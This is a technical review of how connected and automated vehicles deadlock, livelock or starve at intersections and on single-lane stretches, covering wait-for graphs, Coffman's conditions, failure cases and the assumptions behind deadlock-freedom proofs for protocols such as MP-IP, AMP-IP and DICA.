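# Deadlock among connected and automated vehicles at intersections: how failures lead to mutual blocking

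## How automated vehicles share an intersection, and what a deadlock is

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges radio messages with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Since the late 1990s, researchers have been designing ways for such vehicles to cross an intersection without traffic lights. The vehicles or a roadside computer decide the crossing order, and each vehicle adjusts its speed to follow it. The main attraction is that this can save time. A red light holds back whole streams of traffic, including cars whose way is clear, while scheduling each car individually delays only those that would otherwise collide.

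Such an order can break down into a deadlock, a state in which each vehicle in a group waits for another in the group, so none can ever move unless something outside the rules changes. Human drivers also get into deadlocks, and *A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) describes how they resolve them through a mixture of traffic rules, social norms and signals to one another. To resolve a deadlock themselves, automated vehicles can use only the moves their designers gave them.

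### Two ways to settle who goes first

Two cars whose paths cross can collide only where the paths overlap. That area is a conflict zone, and only one vehicle may occupy it at a time. Some designs instead lay a fixed grid over the intersection and apply the same rule to each cell. *Reliable Intersection Protocols Using Vehicular Networks*, by Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues, gives an example in which one car's path runs through cells 8, 7, 6 and 5 and another's through cells 15, 11, 7 and 3. Both paths include cell 7, so one car may have to wait for it. Two cars whose paths share no cells can cross at the same time without slowing down.

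A vehicle normally waits at the stop line, at the edge of the intersection. If the map shows no line, the vehicle computes a virtual one. In the simplest designs reviewed in *Autonomous Intersection Management* (Abbas-Turki, Mualla and colleagues, 2023), the speed controller treats the end of the approach lane as an obstacle until the vehicle has permission to go.

That permission can come from an intersection manager, a roadside computer that vehicles reach by vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) radio. In the version Zheng, Lin and colleagues describe in *Design and Analysis of Delay-Tolerant Intelligent Intersection Management*, an approaching vehicle sends a Request with its route and estimated time of arrival. The manager uses a table of which routes cross to pick vehicles whose routes do not, and sends each a Confirm with a time window. A vehicle may not enter if it has no Confirm or has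 missed its window. A vehicle that has missed its window can send a Cancel, so that the manager can schedule another vehicle without waiting for the window to run out.

Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of this scheme in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, using four one-tenth-scale cars on a figure-eight track and a laptop as manager. When a car entered a two-metre stretch before the crossing, it proposed the speed profile it could comfortably follow. The laptop checked the proposal against the cars already on its schedule, considering the gap to the car in front, the times in each conflict zone and the room on the far side. It then replied with the times at which the car could enter and leave each zone. If the proposal fitted those times, the car had its reservation. If not, it proposed again. The laptop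 could only push the entry later, so the exchange had to end. The cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, until their batteries ran out. Full-size trials typically involve two or three vehicles and a single crossing, so there is still little experience of running continuous traffic this way.

The other arrangement has no manager. Vehicles broadcast their intentions to each other by vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio, and each applies the same priority rule to the messages it receives. Azimi and colleagues prefer this because a computer at every intersection would cost too much, and because an intersection that relies on one stops working properly when it fails. In their scheme, a vehicle sends ENTER messages as it approaches, CROSS messages while inside and EXIT messages after leaving. ENTER and CROSS messages contain the vehicle's identity, its lane and next road, the cells it will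 occupy and its timing. An EXIT message contains little more than the identity.

CAVs can send these details in the optional second part of the Basic Safety Message, the standard broadcast of a CAV's position, heading, speed, acceleration and size. SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), a revision of a standard that dates from 2006, defines the format. Vehicles typically send the message ten times a second, so a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between messages.

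The usual priority rule, with or without a manager, is first come, first served (FCFS), which gives higher priority to the vehicle that arrives earlier. Vehicles can arrive at the same time, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. Azimi and colleagues give priority to the vehicle on the main road and, if that does not break the tie, compare the vehicles' unique identification numbers. Almost any tie-breaker works as long as all the vehicles reach the same result.

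This is easier with a manager, which keeps a single list. Under V2V, each vehicle works out its own copy of the list from its clock, its position estimate and the messages it receives, so the copies can differ. Aoki and Rajkumar give the clearest example, in which several vehicles reach an intersection at nearly the same time and each calculates that it arrived after the others. They all wait at their stop lines even though the intersection is empty. This is called mutual deference, and it happens here without any vehicle breaking a rule.

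### Four conditions for a deadlock

The theory of deadlock comes from computing, where programs can block each other when competing for disks and files. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) sets out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to exist, and applies them to cars. In its example, traffic flows along the sides of a square and a car blocks each corner. The cars compete for road space as their resource.

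Mutual exclusion means that only one user can have a resource at a time, just as two cars cannot occupy the same patch of asphalt. Hold and wait means that a user keeps what it has while waiting for more, so a car cannot give up the space under it until it gets the next one. No preemption means that nobody can take a resource away by force. On the road, this assumes that no outside agent will remove a car. Circular wait means that each car needs the space of the car ahead, and the line of cars runs around the square and back to its start.

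Deadlock cannot arise if any one of the four conditions is missing. Mutual exclusion cannot be removed, because two vehicles cannot occupy the same space. The other three can be, and the remedies that Coffman and colleagues list for computers have counterparts in traffic. A vehicle can reserve its whole path before it crosses the stop line, which removes hold and wait. It can reverse to release the space it holds, which removes the no-preemption condition, though a car behind may block it. A common priority ranking removes circular wait, because if every vehicle waits only for vehicles ranked above it, a chain of waiting vehicles cannot loop back to its start. This works only while all the vehicles use the same ranking. If their rankings differ, two vehicles can each rank the other higher and both wait.

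### Who waits for whom

A wait-for graph can show circular waiting among vehicles. It has one node for each vehicle and an arrow from each waiting vehicle to the one it waits for. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated cars at an intersection, one going straight and the other turning left across its path. The first detects the turn and stops to let the second pass, but the second has also stopped to let the first pass. The graph therefore has an arrow from each car to the other. These arrows form a cycle, because following them from either car leads back to that car. If the second car had completed its turn instead of stopping, it would have had no outgoing arrow, and the first car's wait would have ended a few seconds later.

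Suppose a third car now pulls up behind the first. Its arrow leads into the cycle, so it is stuck too, but it isn't part of the cycle because no arrow leads back to it.

A cycle proves a deadlock only if no vehicle in it can move until the one it waits for has moved. For example, a van may be able to leave by either of two lanes. Car A blocks one lane and is waiting for the van, while car B blocks the other and is about to drive off. The van and car A form a cycle, but once B has gone the van can leave, and then A can too. Chandy, Misra and Haas, in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, point out that a cycle is not enough to prove deadlock when a node needs only one of the nodes it waits for. The graph must contain a knot, which is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. There is no knot in this example, because an arrow leads from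 the van to car B, but B waits for nobody and so no arrow leads back. Vehicles inside an intersection mostly keep to a fixed path, so checking for a cycle is usually enough.

Chandy and colleagues also distinguish deadlocks by what a process waits for, and the distinction applies well to vehicles. In a resource deadlock, vehicles wait for space that others in the group occupy, like the cars around the square or two cars nose to nose on a single-track lane. In a communication deadlock, they wait for messages. For example, two vehicles at an empty intersection may each be waiting for the other's EXIT message. Neither will send it because neither will cross, though both keep broadcasting their positions ten times a second.

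Mutual deference is a communication deadlock. It fits the four conditions badly if one reads them as describing road space, because neither car holds the conflict zone. The zone is empty, and either car could drive through it immediately if the other's intentions were clear.

Chandy and colleagues require three conditions for a communication deadlock: every member of the group is idle, each waits only for other members, and no message is in transit between them. A late message does not create a deadlock, because its arrival ends the wait. Their model excludes lost messages, since they assume that every message arrives correctly after a finite delay. Radio communication at a busy intersection does not guarantee this. A vehicle can be left waiting for a message from another that has already driven away. Papers on intersections often call this a deadlock too, although the vehicle that left is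 not waiting for any other.

### Other ways for traffic to stand still

Livelock is a state in which vehicles or messages stay active but none makes progress. In the standard example, given in teaching notes from the University of Virginia, the parties detect a deadlock, back off, try again and end up in the same deadlock. Two cars that block each other and repeatedly reverse and advance at the same time are in livelock.

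Zheng and colleagues found a subtler case with a single vehicle and an empty intersection. The vehicle repeats its Request every time unit until it gets a valid answer, the manager sends Confirms at the same interval, and each message takes a tenth of a unit to arrive. The vehicle accepts a Confirm only if it answers the latest Request. By the time each Confirm arrives, the vehicle has sent a newer Request, so it discards the Confirm and the exchange repeats forever. Livelock is a better word for this than their term, deadlock, because the vehicle and manager keep exchanging messages and there is no second vehicle to wait for. They fixed the problem by letting the vehicle use any Confirm whose time window it could still meet.

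Starvation occurs when one vehicle is kept waiting while others continue to cross. For example, a rule that always favors the main road could hold a car on the side street for as long as the main-road traffic lasts. This can happen without a cycle, because the vehicles the car is waiting for do cross, but new ones take their place. Liveness, meaning that every vehicle that asks to cross eventually does, therefore requires more than freedom from deadlock. Lu (2018), in *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic*, treats the two as separate problems and offers a proof for each.

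Gridlock occurs across a network of intersections. A queue from one intersection reaches back into the next and blocks it, and the queue there may block a third. Liveness at every intersection is necessary to prevent this but not sufficient, since a manager can grant permissions correctly while the exit road is full. If the queues form a ring, each waits for the next, as the cars around the square do, but the ring spans several intersections and each controller manages only one.

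A broken-down vehicle can stop the others without causing a deadlock. In the mini-car tests, a flat battery in one car occasionally stopped all four, because Farina and colleagues had programmed every car to stop whenever central scheduling was suspended. To a bystander this looks like a deadlock, but in the graph the chain of waiting ends at the dead car, which isn't waiting for any other, and a new battery solves the problem. In a true deadlock, every vehicle may be in working order. As Cheng and colleagues stress, seeing that the cars have stopped is therefore not enough to recognise a deadlock. One also has to know, or guess, what each car is waiting for.

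### Safety against liveness

Zheng and colleagues define safety as the requirement that vehicles with conflicting routes never be in the intersection at the same time. Vehicles that never move meet this requirement, so a protocol also needs liveness, which requires that some vehicle go. A good protocol can provide both as long as every vehicle has complete and correct information. A vehicle with a doubtful sensor reading or a missing message needs a default action, and stopping is nearly always the one that avoids a crash. When every vehicle at the intersection stops to avoid hitting the others, the result is a deadlock.

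Designs differ in whether a vehicle may proceed by default. Abbas-Turki and colleagues cite one V2V design in which a vehicle has a "Go" sign until it discovers other vehicles, and several more cautious designs in which it has a "Stop" sign until a server grants a "Go". If the relevant message is lost, two cars may both drive on in the first design, while a car stays stopped in the others.

Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019), in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, faced the same trade-off while revising a protocol in which vehicles ask one another for permission to cross. In the original, each permission expired after a set time, so a lost message could not block the intersection for ever. But if the vehicle with permission had to stop halfway across, its permission still expired, and another vehicle could receive permission to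 drive into its path. The revised protocol drops the timer, and the crossing vehicle keeps its priority until it announces that it has left. This is safe however long the vehicle takes, but one lost announcement could again block the intersection. The waiting vehicles therefore check regularly, using shared positions and a map, whether the other has gone. This seems a sensible repair, though it relies on position data, which can also be wrong or fail to arrive.

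*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that presented academic methods for testing automated driving to practitioners, reports that they considered deadlocks among several vehicles less critical than collisions and not a current priority. They said deadlocks may matter more once many automated vehicles share the same streets. Ranking collisions as more serious is reasonable, since they can kill people while a blocked intersection causes delays. But that is a weaker reason to leave deadlocks untested, because a few stationary cars can close a road to everyone behind them, and such cases should be more common the more strongly a vehicle's software is designed to favor stopping.

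## The situations in which vehicles block each other

Aoki and Rajkumar sort vehicle deadlocks by cause. Some follow a system failure, meaning a fault in a vehicle's control, communication, localisation (its estimate of its own position) or time synchronisation. Others result from what they call a large intersection, where two vehicles cannot detect each other until both are inside. They illustrate five cases, (a) to (e), and say that only (e) can happen without a system failure.

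The five cases are a good starting list, but other papers describe deadlocks that fit neither heading, such as four cars with no faults that block each other in the middle of an ordinary crossroads. It also helps to distinguish deadlocks by whether a car is standing in the disputed space. If the space is empty, the deadlock ends as soon as one car drives on. If it is occupied, the car in it has to move out of the way, perhaps by reversing, so agreeing on who goes first isn't enough.

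### Everyone waits and the road is empty

In case (a), cars that arrive at nearly the same time each yield to the others. With two cars, the wait-for graph has an arrow each way, and with four, each car may have arrows to the other three. Aoki and Rajkumar attribute this to localisation errors or badly synchronised clocks, since either can distort a car's estimate of who arrived first. They describe a system-failure deadlock in general as one where at least one vehicle has failed to stop in the right place. That description doesn't quite cover this case, because every car may have stopped exactly where it should.

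Vehicles with accurate clocks and positions can still end up waiting for each other if their rule does not settle ties. In *A low-cost Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Intersection Management* (2023), each vehicle calculates the largest set of waiting vehicles that can cross together, and that set goes first, but several sets may be equally large. Suppose traffic drives on the right and four cars are waiting. One is due to go straight from west to east, and another is due to turn right from the south into the same exit road. The third is due to go straight from east to west, and the fourth is due to turn right from the north into the third car's exit road. Each car conflicts with only one other, so the largest sets are pairs, and there are four of them. If every car picks a pair that leaves itself out, all four wait. The graph then has two separate cycles, each between a car going straight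 and the car turning right into the same exit road.

The paper's remedy is to make all the vehicles choose the same set. It reports checking all 255 cases in which each of the four approaches has either no car or one car going left, right or straight on, excluding the empty intersection. A mismatch can cause something worse than deadlock. If two cars need the same exit and each chooses a pair that includes itself, both will go and could collide.

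Cars that have no common ranking can also deadlock. In the example from Cheng and colleagues, cars going straight and cars turning left stop for each other. Faulty perception cannot explain this, because the cars in their tests received their view of the scene directly from the simulator, without sensor errors.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern between a car going straight on and one turning right, and at a motorway merge. In the merge, one car slowed down to join a platoon, a group of vehicles driving close together, while the platoon's leader slowed down to keep clear of that car. Both cars ran OpenCDA, driving software that supports cooperation by radio. Exchanging messages is therefore not enough to prevent blocking if the cars have no rule for using the messages to decide which goes first.

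Software that prevents collisions can create this standoff too. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated cars whose planned paths conflict at an intersection without traffic lights. A safety system takes over each car separately and avoids the crash, but neither car has the view of the whole scene needed to determine which should yield, so each waits for the other. *CoSafe* proposes that a roadside unit let one car proceed and slow the other down.

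These cases are hard to place in Aoki and Rajkumar's division, because no component has failed and the intersection can be an ordinary size. The vehicles lack a shared decision about which goes first.

Permissions can form a cycle as well. In the protocol of Casimiro and colleagues, a vehicle needs permission from every relevant vehicle with higher priority, and each vehicle can give permission to only one other at a time. Suppose cars 1 and 2 both need permission from cars 3 and 4, and ask at the same moment. Because of message delays, car 3 receives car 1's request first and car 4 receives car 2's first. Each grants the first request and refuses the second. Car 1 still needs permission from car 4, which has given it to car 2, and car 2 still needs permission from car 3, which has given it to car 1. The cycle runs from car 1 to 4 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, though no car has entered the intersection.

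Ordinary message delays can cause this even when no message is lost. The protocol then makes both requesters release the permissions they hold and start again, so livelock is more of a danger than permanent deadlock. Casimiro and colleagues suggest making the car with the newer request back off long enough for the other to collect all its permissions.

### A car stands where another has to pass

In cases (b) and (c), a car has passed its stop line and is waiting for an oncoming car that has priority. The oncoming car can't go because the waiting car is in its path. There is again an arrow each way, but one car is waiting because of priority and the other is waiting for road space. The two cars can therefore block each other even when they agree on who goes first.

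Aoki and Rajkumar explain both pictures as the result of a control failure or a localisation failure. After a control failure, the car may have an accurate position estimate that shows it has overrun the line, whereas after a localisation failure it may calculate that it is still outside the intersection and so have no reason to move.

In case (d), a car stops at a virtual stop line, but a larger vehicle then comes the other way and needs more room, so the waiting car has to recalculate the line and move back. Aoki and Rajkumar count this among the cases that a perfect system would avoid. That seems too strict, because the car may know its position exactly and stop where it planned to, and be wrong only about the size of vehicle to allow for. Azimi and colleagues exclude the problem from their protocols by assuming that all vehicles have a similar shape and size.

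Further inside the intersection, four cars can form a ring. Azimi and colleagues show how this happens when every car advances as far as it can without a collision. Their grid has four rows of four cells, numbered from left to right and top to bottom, so the centre cells are 6, 7, 10 and 11. With north at the top, the ring looks like this:

| Car | Direction | Cell it holds | Cell it needs next | Car it waits for |
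|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | South | 6 | 10 | D |
| D | East | 10 | 11 | C |
| C | North | 11 | 7 | B |
| B | West | 7 | 6 | A |

This is the same deadlock as in Coffman and colleagues' example of cars around a square, but within a single intersection. It can occur without any failure if the rules let cars enter whenever the next cell is free.

Azimi and colleagues prevent the ring by keeping each car out of any cell that a higher-ranked car still needs, but a car that stops slightly too late could still complete it. Suppose A ranks highest, followed by B, C and D. The rule allows A to be in cell 6, B in cell 7 and C in cell 11, while D has to wait in cell 9. If D stops one cell too late, in cell 10, it completes the ring. In the paper, each cell is five metres wide, so an overrun of about one car length could be enough.

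### The car behind holds the reservation

An intersection manager lets a car reserve space before reaching it. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2014) describes car A waiting in front of car B in a lane where B can't safely overtake. Both request the same part of the intersection for the same time. If B's request arrives first, the manager grants B the reservation and refuses A. B is then waiting for the road space that A occupies, while A is waiting for B to give up its entry in the manager's schedule.

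Lu explains one way a manager can come to clear the second car before the first. The leader's route may conflict with cars that already have permission, while the follower's does not. For example, the leader may want to turn left across the path of an oncoming car while the follower wants to go straight. The manager refuses the leader and accepts the follower. Once the oncoming car has gone, the leader is still stuck because the follower's reservation covers part of the leader's path.

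*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes another way that vehicles can block each other. Cars further back predicted that they would soon speed up, so they reserved space and time that the front car needed. In the early simulations, a congested lane stayed congested even after the simulator had stopped adding cars to it.

The two papers differ on how serious this is. Dresner and Stone write that the cycle can repeat many times, but that every vehicle eventually gets through because the front car may get a reservation just after the cars behind cancel theirs. Vasirani and Ossowski call it a deadlock if B always sends its request before A does. Each cancellation gives A a chance to reserve, so the blocking is permanent only if B is first every time. Even then, it is strictly a livelock, because the cars keep sending requests.

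Refusing a car until the one in front has a reservation would solve the problem, but Dresner and Stone could not enforce this rule directly because vehicles in their system do not report their positions. Their manager instead estimates a car's distance from the intersection by multiplying its proposed arrival speed by the time until it arrives. A car that proposes to arrive in three seconds at ten metres per second is estimated to be 30 metres away. When a request fails because of a conflict, the manager rejects requests from further back in that lane until another request from the lane succeeds. A car standing at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so after its first refusal no car behind it can get a reservation before it does.

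The estimate assumes constant speed and can be wrong. Vasirani and Ossowski point out that the filter prevents deadlock, although cars may still block each other for a while. Lu's manager considers only the head vehicle in each lane, which is simpler but requires each car to know whether it is the head. A lost request from the leader can also let the follower in first, so the manager's rules are not always the cause of the problem.

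Dresner and Stone also report a standstill that did not depend on a cycle of waiting cars. The first version of their system required each car to cross at constant speed. A car that had braked on the approach therefore had to cross slowly, so it occupied the intersection for longer and delayed others. Traffic crossed more and more slowly and could not recover from even slight braking. They call this a deadlock too, and solved it by letting cars accelerate inside the intersection.

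### Two cars meet on a long shared stretch

In case (e), two cars block each other although no component has failed and neither car has broken a rule. They enter a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, each finding it clear because the other is too far away for its sensors or radio to detect. By the time they detect each other, both are inside and neither can pass.

The whole stretch is a critical section, meaning shared road that vehicles must take turns to use. Aoki and Rajkumar give single-track lanes and large centre turn lanes as examples, and say similar conflicts occur at roadworks where traffic in both directions must share one lane.

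Whether this can happen without a failure depends on the length of the stretch, L, and the distance at which the cars can detect each other, R. If R is at least as long as L, a car about to enter can detect any car already inside and wait for it. If L is longer, there is a period when it can't. A car travelling at speed v has covered a distance of vt after t seconds, so it is L − vt from the far end. A second car arriving there will fail to detect it as long as

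t < (L − R) / v.

If a lane is 600 metres long and cars travel at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a detection range of 400 metres, a car at one end cannot detect a car that enters at the other end for the first 20 seconds. If it enters during that time, the two will meet. With only ten cars an hour arriving at random from each end, about one car in ten would meet another in this way, counting cars that enter the far end up to 20 seconds before or after it. A bend or a hill that cut the detection range to 200 metres would double the undetected period to 40 seconds.

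Once two cars meet on a single-lane stretch, each holds the road that the other needs, so each waits for the other. This is a pure resource deadlock. The cars can now communicate and may quickly agree which should go first, but the other still has to reverse. Reserving the stretch in advance would not have helped if the oncoming car was out of range. Equipment that cars at both ends could communicate with would help, much as temporary traffic lights at roadworks help human drivers.

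Human drivers on single-track roads use passing places, short widenings where one car can pull in while another goes by. Aoki and Rajkumar's recovery protocol, A-DRIVE, is based on the same idea and sends back the car that can reverse more easily. This depends on how far each car is from the nearest passing place and how many cars are behind it. A car with two others behind it cannot reverse until they do, so when a single car meets a queue, the single car is usually the better one to move.

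This works only if the passing places have enough room. Aoki and Rajkumar assume that they always do and leave shortages to future work. A passing place with room for one car will not help much if queues have formed on both sides of it.

Their simulations do not test the range limit that defines case (e). They used single-track stretches of 10 to 100 metres and a radio range of 400 metres, so a car at one end should have been within range of the other end. In their illustrated example, two cars enter a stretch of roadworks at almost the same time. The simulator also modelled lost messages, which could have kept cars from detecting each other. The claim that deadlock can occur without a failure therefore rests on a geometric argument, which is convincing but does not establish how often this would happen on real roads.

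### Matching situations to causes

The same situation can have several causes. Two cars may meet nose to nose because the road was longer than their radio range, because a message was lost, or because each calculated that it had arrived first. Their positions would look the same in all three cases, so they would not be enough to identify the cause.

One failure can also lead to several situations. A localisation error can put a car past its stop line, as in cases (b) and (c), or distort estimated arrival times and leave every car waiting, as in case (a). At a busy intersection, it could also send a car one cell too far and complete a ring. Aoki and Rajkumar list communication failure as a cause but do not connect it to any of their five pictures. Such a failure can plausibly contribute to most situations in which cars depend on messages to settle their order.

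In the table below, "named" means a paper discussed above gives the cause, and "possible" means the cause follows from the vehicles' positions and what they are waiting for. A dash means there is no obvious connection.

| Situation | Control failure | Localisation error | Clock error | Lost or late message | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wait at their stop lines (a) | – | named | named | possible | named |
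| Two cars each stop for the other before the conflict zone | – | possible | – | possible | named |
| Two cars each hold a permission the other needs | – | – | – | named | – |
| A car stands past its stop line (b, c) | named | named | – | – | – |
| A virtual stop line leaves too little room (d) | named | named | – | – | possible |
| Four cars form a ring inside the intersection | possible | possible | possible | possible | named |
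| The follower has a reservation and the leader does not | – | – | – | possible | named |
| Two cars meet on a long shared stretch (e) | – | possible | possible | possible | named |

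## What the proofs of deadlock freedom assume

Four cars with no faults can block one another in a ring inside an intersection only if their rules allow it. Several papers propose rules that prevent this, and prove that they do. Most of the proofs are short and convincing, but they assume that cars know exactly where they are, stop exactly where they should and agree on who goes first.

### A rule that prevents the ring

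Azimi and colleagues designed the Maximum Progression Intersection Protocol (MP-IP) for cars that coordinate by vehicle-to-vehicle communication. In their earlier protocols, a car that had to give way waited at the edge of the intersection until the other car announced that it had left. Under MP-IP, the car giving way enters the intersection and stops just before the first cell that the two paths share. In their simulations, MP-IP cut the average delay by 71% compared with traffic lights that stay green for ten seconds, while one of the earlier protocols cut it by 49%.

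Each car broadcasts a list of the cell it is in and the cells it has yet to cross. When it leaves a cell, it removes that cell from the list, which signals to any waiting car that the cell is free. If two cars' lists share a cell, the lower-ranked car may not enter any cell on the higher-ranked car's list.

The four cars from the ring all go straight on. Car A drives south through cells 2, 6, 10 and 14, and car B drives west through 8, 7, 6 and 5. Car C drives north through 15, 11, 7 and 3, and car D drives east through 9, 10, 11 and 12. In this example, each car can advance one cell per step if the next cell was empty at the previous step.

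Without the MP-IP rule, the cars are in cells 2, 8, 15 and 9 at step 1 and complete the ring at step 2, in cells 6, 7, 11 and 10. With the rule, and with A ranked highest, followed by B, C and D, they all get through:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | gone | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | gone | gone | 3 | 11 |
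| 7 | gone | gone | gone | 12 |

The difference comes at step 2, when D stays in cell 9 because cell 10 is on A's list. A can then drive into cell 10, which frees cell 6 for B, and B's move frees cell 7 for C. D crosses three steps later than it would have on an empty road.

The same reasoning works for a ring of any size. Suppose each car in a ring needs the cell that the next car occupies, and h is the highest-ranked car in the ring. A lower-ranked car, k, occupies the cell that h needs next. That cell is on both cars' lists, so the rule bars k from every cell on h's list, including the one k occupies. This is a contradiction, so no such ring can form.

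Azimi and colleagues write out this proof for only one pattern of priorities, in which every car except the highest-ranked waits for the car ranked just above it. In a ring of four cars, only 4 of the 24 possible rankings fit this pattern. The argument from the highest-ranked car applies to all 24, so the theorem holds even though the printed proof is incomplete.

The proof also assumes that new arrivals rank below the cars already inside the intersection. The rule can keep a car from entering a cell, but it cannot remove one that is already there when a higher-ranked car arrives. FCFS meets this condition. Azimi and colleagues also simulated a variant that gave busier roads higher priority, and found that it reduced delays. In that variant, a new arrival could outrank a car already standing in its path, so the proof would not apply unless cars inside the intersection kept their precedence.

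### Letting the lower-ranked car go first

MP-IP can make a car wait for another that is still some way off. The advanced version, AMP-IP, lets the lower-ranked car go through a shared cell first if it has time to clear it. If A ranks above B and they share cell c, B may go first when

AT(B, c) + Θ < AT(A, c),

where AT is the time at which a car expects to reach the cell and Θ is a safety interval of two seconds. If A is five seconds away from the cell, B may go first only if it is less than three seconds away. The printed algorithm has B's arrival time on both sides, a condition that no car could ever meet, but the accompanying text makes the intended comparison clear.

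The two seconds are based on the time an average car needs to cross a five-metre cell from rest. At an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, this is √(2 × 5 / 3), or about 1.83 seconds, which Azimi and colleagues round up. Two seconds may be too short, because if a car "arrives" when its front bumper enters the cell, a 4.5-metre car must travel 9.5 metres before its rear bumper is out, which takes about 2.5 seconds from rest.

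The proof closely follows the one for MP-IP. In a deadlock, a lower-ranked car would be in a cell that a higher-ranked car has reached and needs. The lower-ranked car would therefore have failed to clear the cell in time, so the rule should have kept it out.

But the rule relies on a forecast the car makes before it enters, while the proof relies on when the car actually leaves, and these match only if the forecast is correct. Under AMP-IP, a car that breaks down in a cell it was allowed to enter can therefore block a higher-ranked car it knows about. This cannot happen under MP-IP, because the cell would be on none of those cars' lists.

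A car also has to check all its conflicts together. In the four-car example, D may enter cell 10 ahead of A only if it can also clear cell 11 ahead of C. Otherwise D could get stuck in cell 10 and complete the ring.

### A timetable that the manager only adds to

Lu uses an algorithm called DICA, in which an intersection manager sets the crossing order. The first car in each lane sends the manager its planned path and timing. The manager turns these into a series of rectangles, each marking the area of road the car will occupy at a given moment, and compares them with the rectangles of the cars it has already confirmed. If any overlap in both space and time, it delays the new car until none do. It never changes a plan after confirming it.

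The proof of deadlock freedom is by induction, adding one car at a time. With no cars confirmed, there can be no deadlock. If all the confirmed cars can cross, they still can after the manager confirms another, because their plans stay the same. The new car can cross too, because the manager has fitted its plan around theirs. In the wait-for graph, every arrow leads from a car to one that the manager confirmed earlier, so the arrows cannot form a cycle.

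Lu's second proof rules out starvation. The manager handles the cars at the front of the lanes in the order they came within radio range, so a car that arrives later cannot get ahead of one already waiting at the front of its lane. The waiting car may have to let every other car in range go first, but their number is limited. Lu's simulated intersection has eight approach lanes, each with 50 metres of road in range, and the cars are five metres long, so at most 79 others could be ahead of it even if they were bumper to bumper.

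MP-IP removes circular wait, one of the four conditions for deadlock. DICA removes another, hold and wait, by giving each car a timed path all the way across the intersection before it enters.

Lu's proof assumes that cars know their position and speed precisely and follow their confirmed plans exactly, and that messages arrive correctly and on time. For real traffic, Lu suggests enlarging the rectangles to allow for tracking errors, adding time for late messages and having the receiver acknowledge each message. These measures work for errors of limited size, but they do not help if a confirmed car stops in the middle of the intersection and stays there, because the induction assumes that all confirmed cars eventually leave.

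### Checking a schedule before using it

MP-IP ranks whole cars, so for any two cars, the same one goes first wherever their paths cross. In *Graph-Based Modeling, Scheduling, and Verification for Intersection Management of Intelligent Vehicles*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) let the order differ between conflict zones and check each schedule for deadlock. Their graph has a node for each car's passage through each zone, and arrows showing which passage must come first. When cars from different lanes share a zone, the scheduler must choose their order.

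If the arrows form a cycle, the schedule is impossible. But a schedule can deadlock even without a cycle, as Shenai and Kabeer (2020) explain in a student presentation on the paper with the same title. Suppose car 1 drives directly from zone 1 to zone 3, while car 2 drives from zone 1 through zone 2 to zone 3. The schedule puts car 1 first in zone 1 and car 2 first in zone 3. The passages then have a consistent order, in which car 1 passes through zone 1, then car 2 passes through zones 1, 2 and 3, and finally car 1 passes through zone 3.

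This fails on the road because car 1 cannot leave zone 1 until it can enter zone 3, and it cannot enter zone 3 until car 2 has passed through. Car 2 cannot get to zone 3 while car 1 is in zone 1.

If car 2 instead goes first in zone 1 and car 1 goes first in zone 3, car 2 can drive through zone 1 and wait in zone 2 while car 1 passes, and both get across. A single ranking of the cars would rule out this schedule as well as the one that deadlocks. An order that differs between zones can be safe if there is somewhere to wait between them, which is why Lin and colleagues need a separate check.

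One of the two tests uses a second graph, whose nodes are moves from one zone to the next. An arrow means that one car must free a zone before another can make its move, and the schedule can deadlock exactly when this graph has a cycle. In the failed schedule, car 1 can move from zone 1 to zone 3 only after car 2 has cleared zone 3, but car 2 can clear it only after car 1 has moved.

The other check uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. An event can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token. When a car leaves a zone, a place receives a token, which allows the next car in. If some place can never receive its token, the schedule has a deadlock.

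The scheduler runs a check each time it decides which car goes first in a zone, and if the schedule fails the check, it tries the opposite order. Revising many earlier choices would take too long, so it schedules the cars in batches, with earlier arrivals going first. According to Shenai and Kabeer, the model assumes perfect communication with no delay, and cars that are either stopped or moving at constant speed. The guarantee therefore covers only the checked schedule, and only if the cars follow it.

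### A shared mistake and a disagreement

None of these proofs depends on the order being correct. Suppose A reaches the intersection before B, but both cars list B first. B goes, and A loses a few seconds. The MP-IP proof still holds because it doesn't use the cars' true arrival times. But if each car lists the other first, both wait in mutual deference. If each lists itself first, both go, and they may collide or stop in each other's way.

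The proof takes the highest-ranked car in the ring and concludes that the car blocking it should have stayed out of the cell. This step fails when the blocking car's own list ranks it above the car it blocks. The rule, applied to that list, then lets it enter the cell, and the ring can close.

A completely arbitrary order works as long as every car uses it. Suppose that the paths of four waiting cars all conflict, so that only one can go at a time, and each car ranks the four at random, independently of the others. The chance that no car puts itself first, so that all four wait, is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. The chance that two or more put themselves first is about 26%. If all four used the same random ranking, exactly one would go first every time. Real cars would disagree much less often than in this example.

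*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes the same problem for two cars that meet in a narrow corridor with a waiting lane. Either car can pull into the lane while the other drives past, but each may decide that the other should pull in.

Cars that use the same rule can still disagree if they apply it to different information. *A low-cost Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Intersection Management* lets the largest set of compatible cars go first. If several sets are equally large, the one with the highest-priority lane goes first, with lanes ranked clockwise from north. The paper's proof rules out the cars choosing different sets because the algorithm gives only one answer for each situation. This requires the cars to see the same situation, which they do by reading each other's turn signals.

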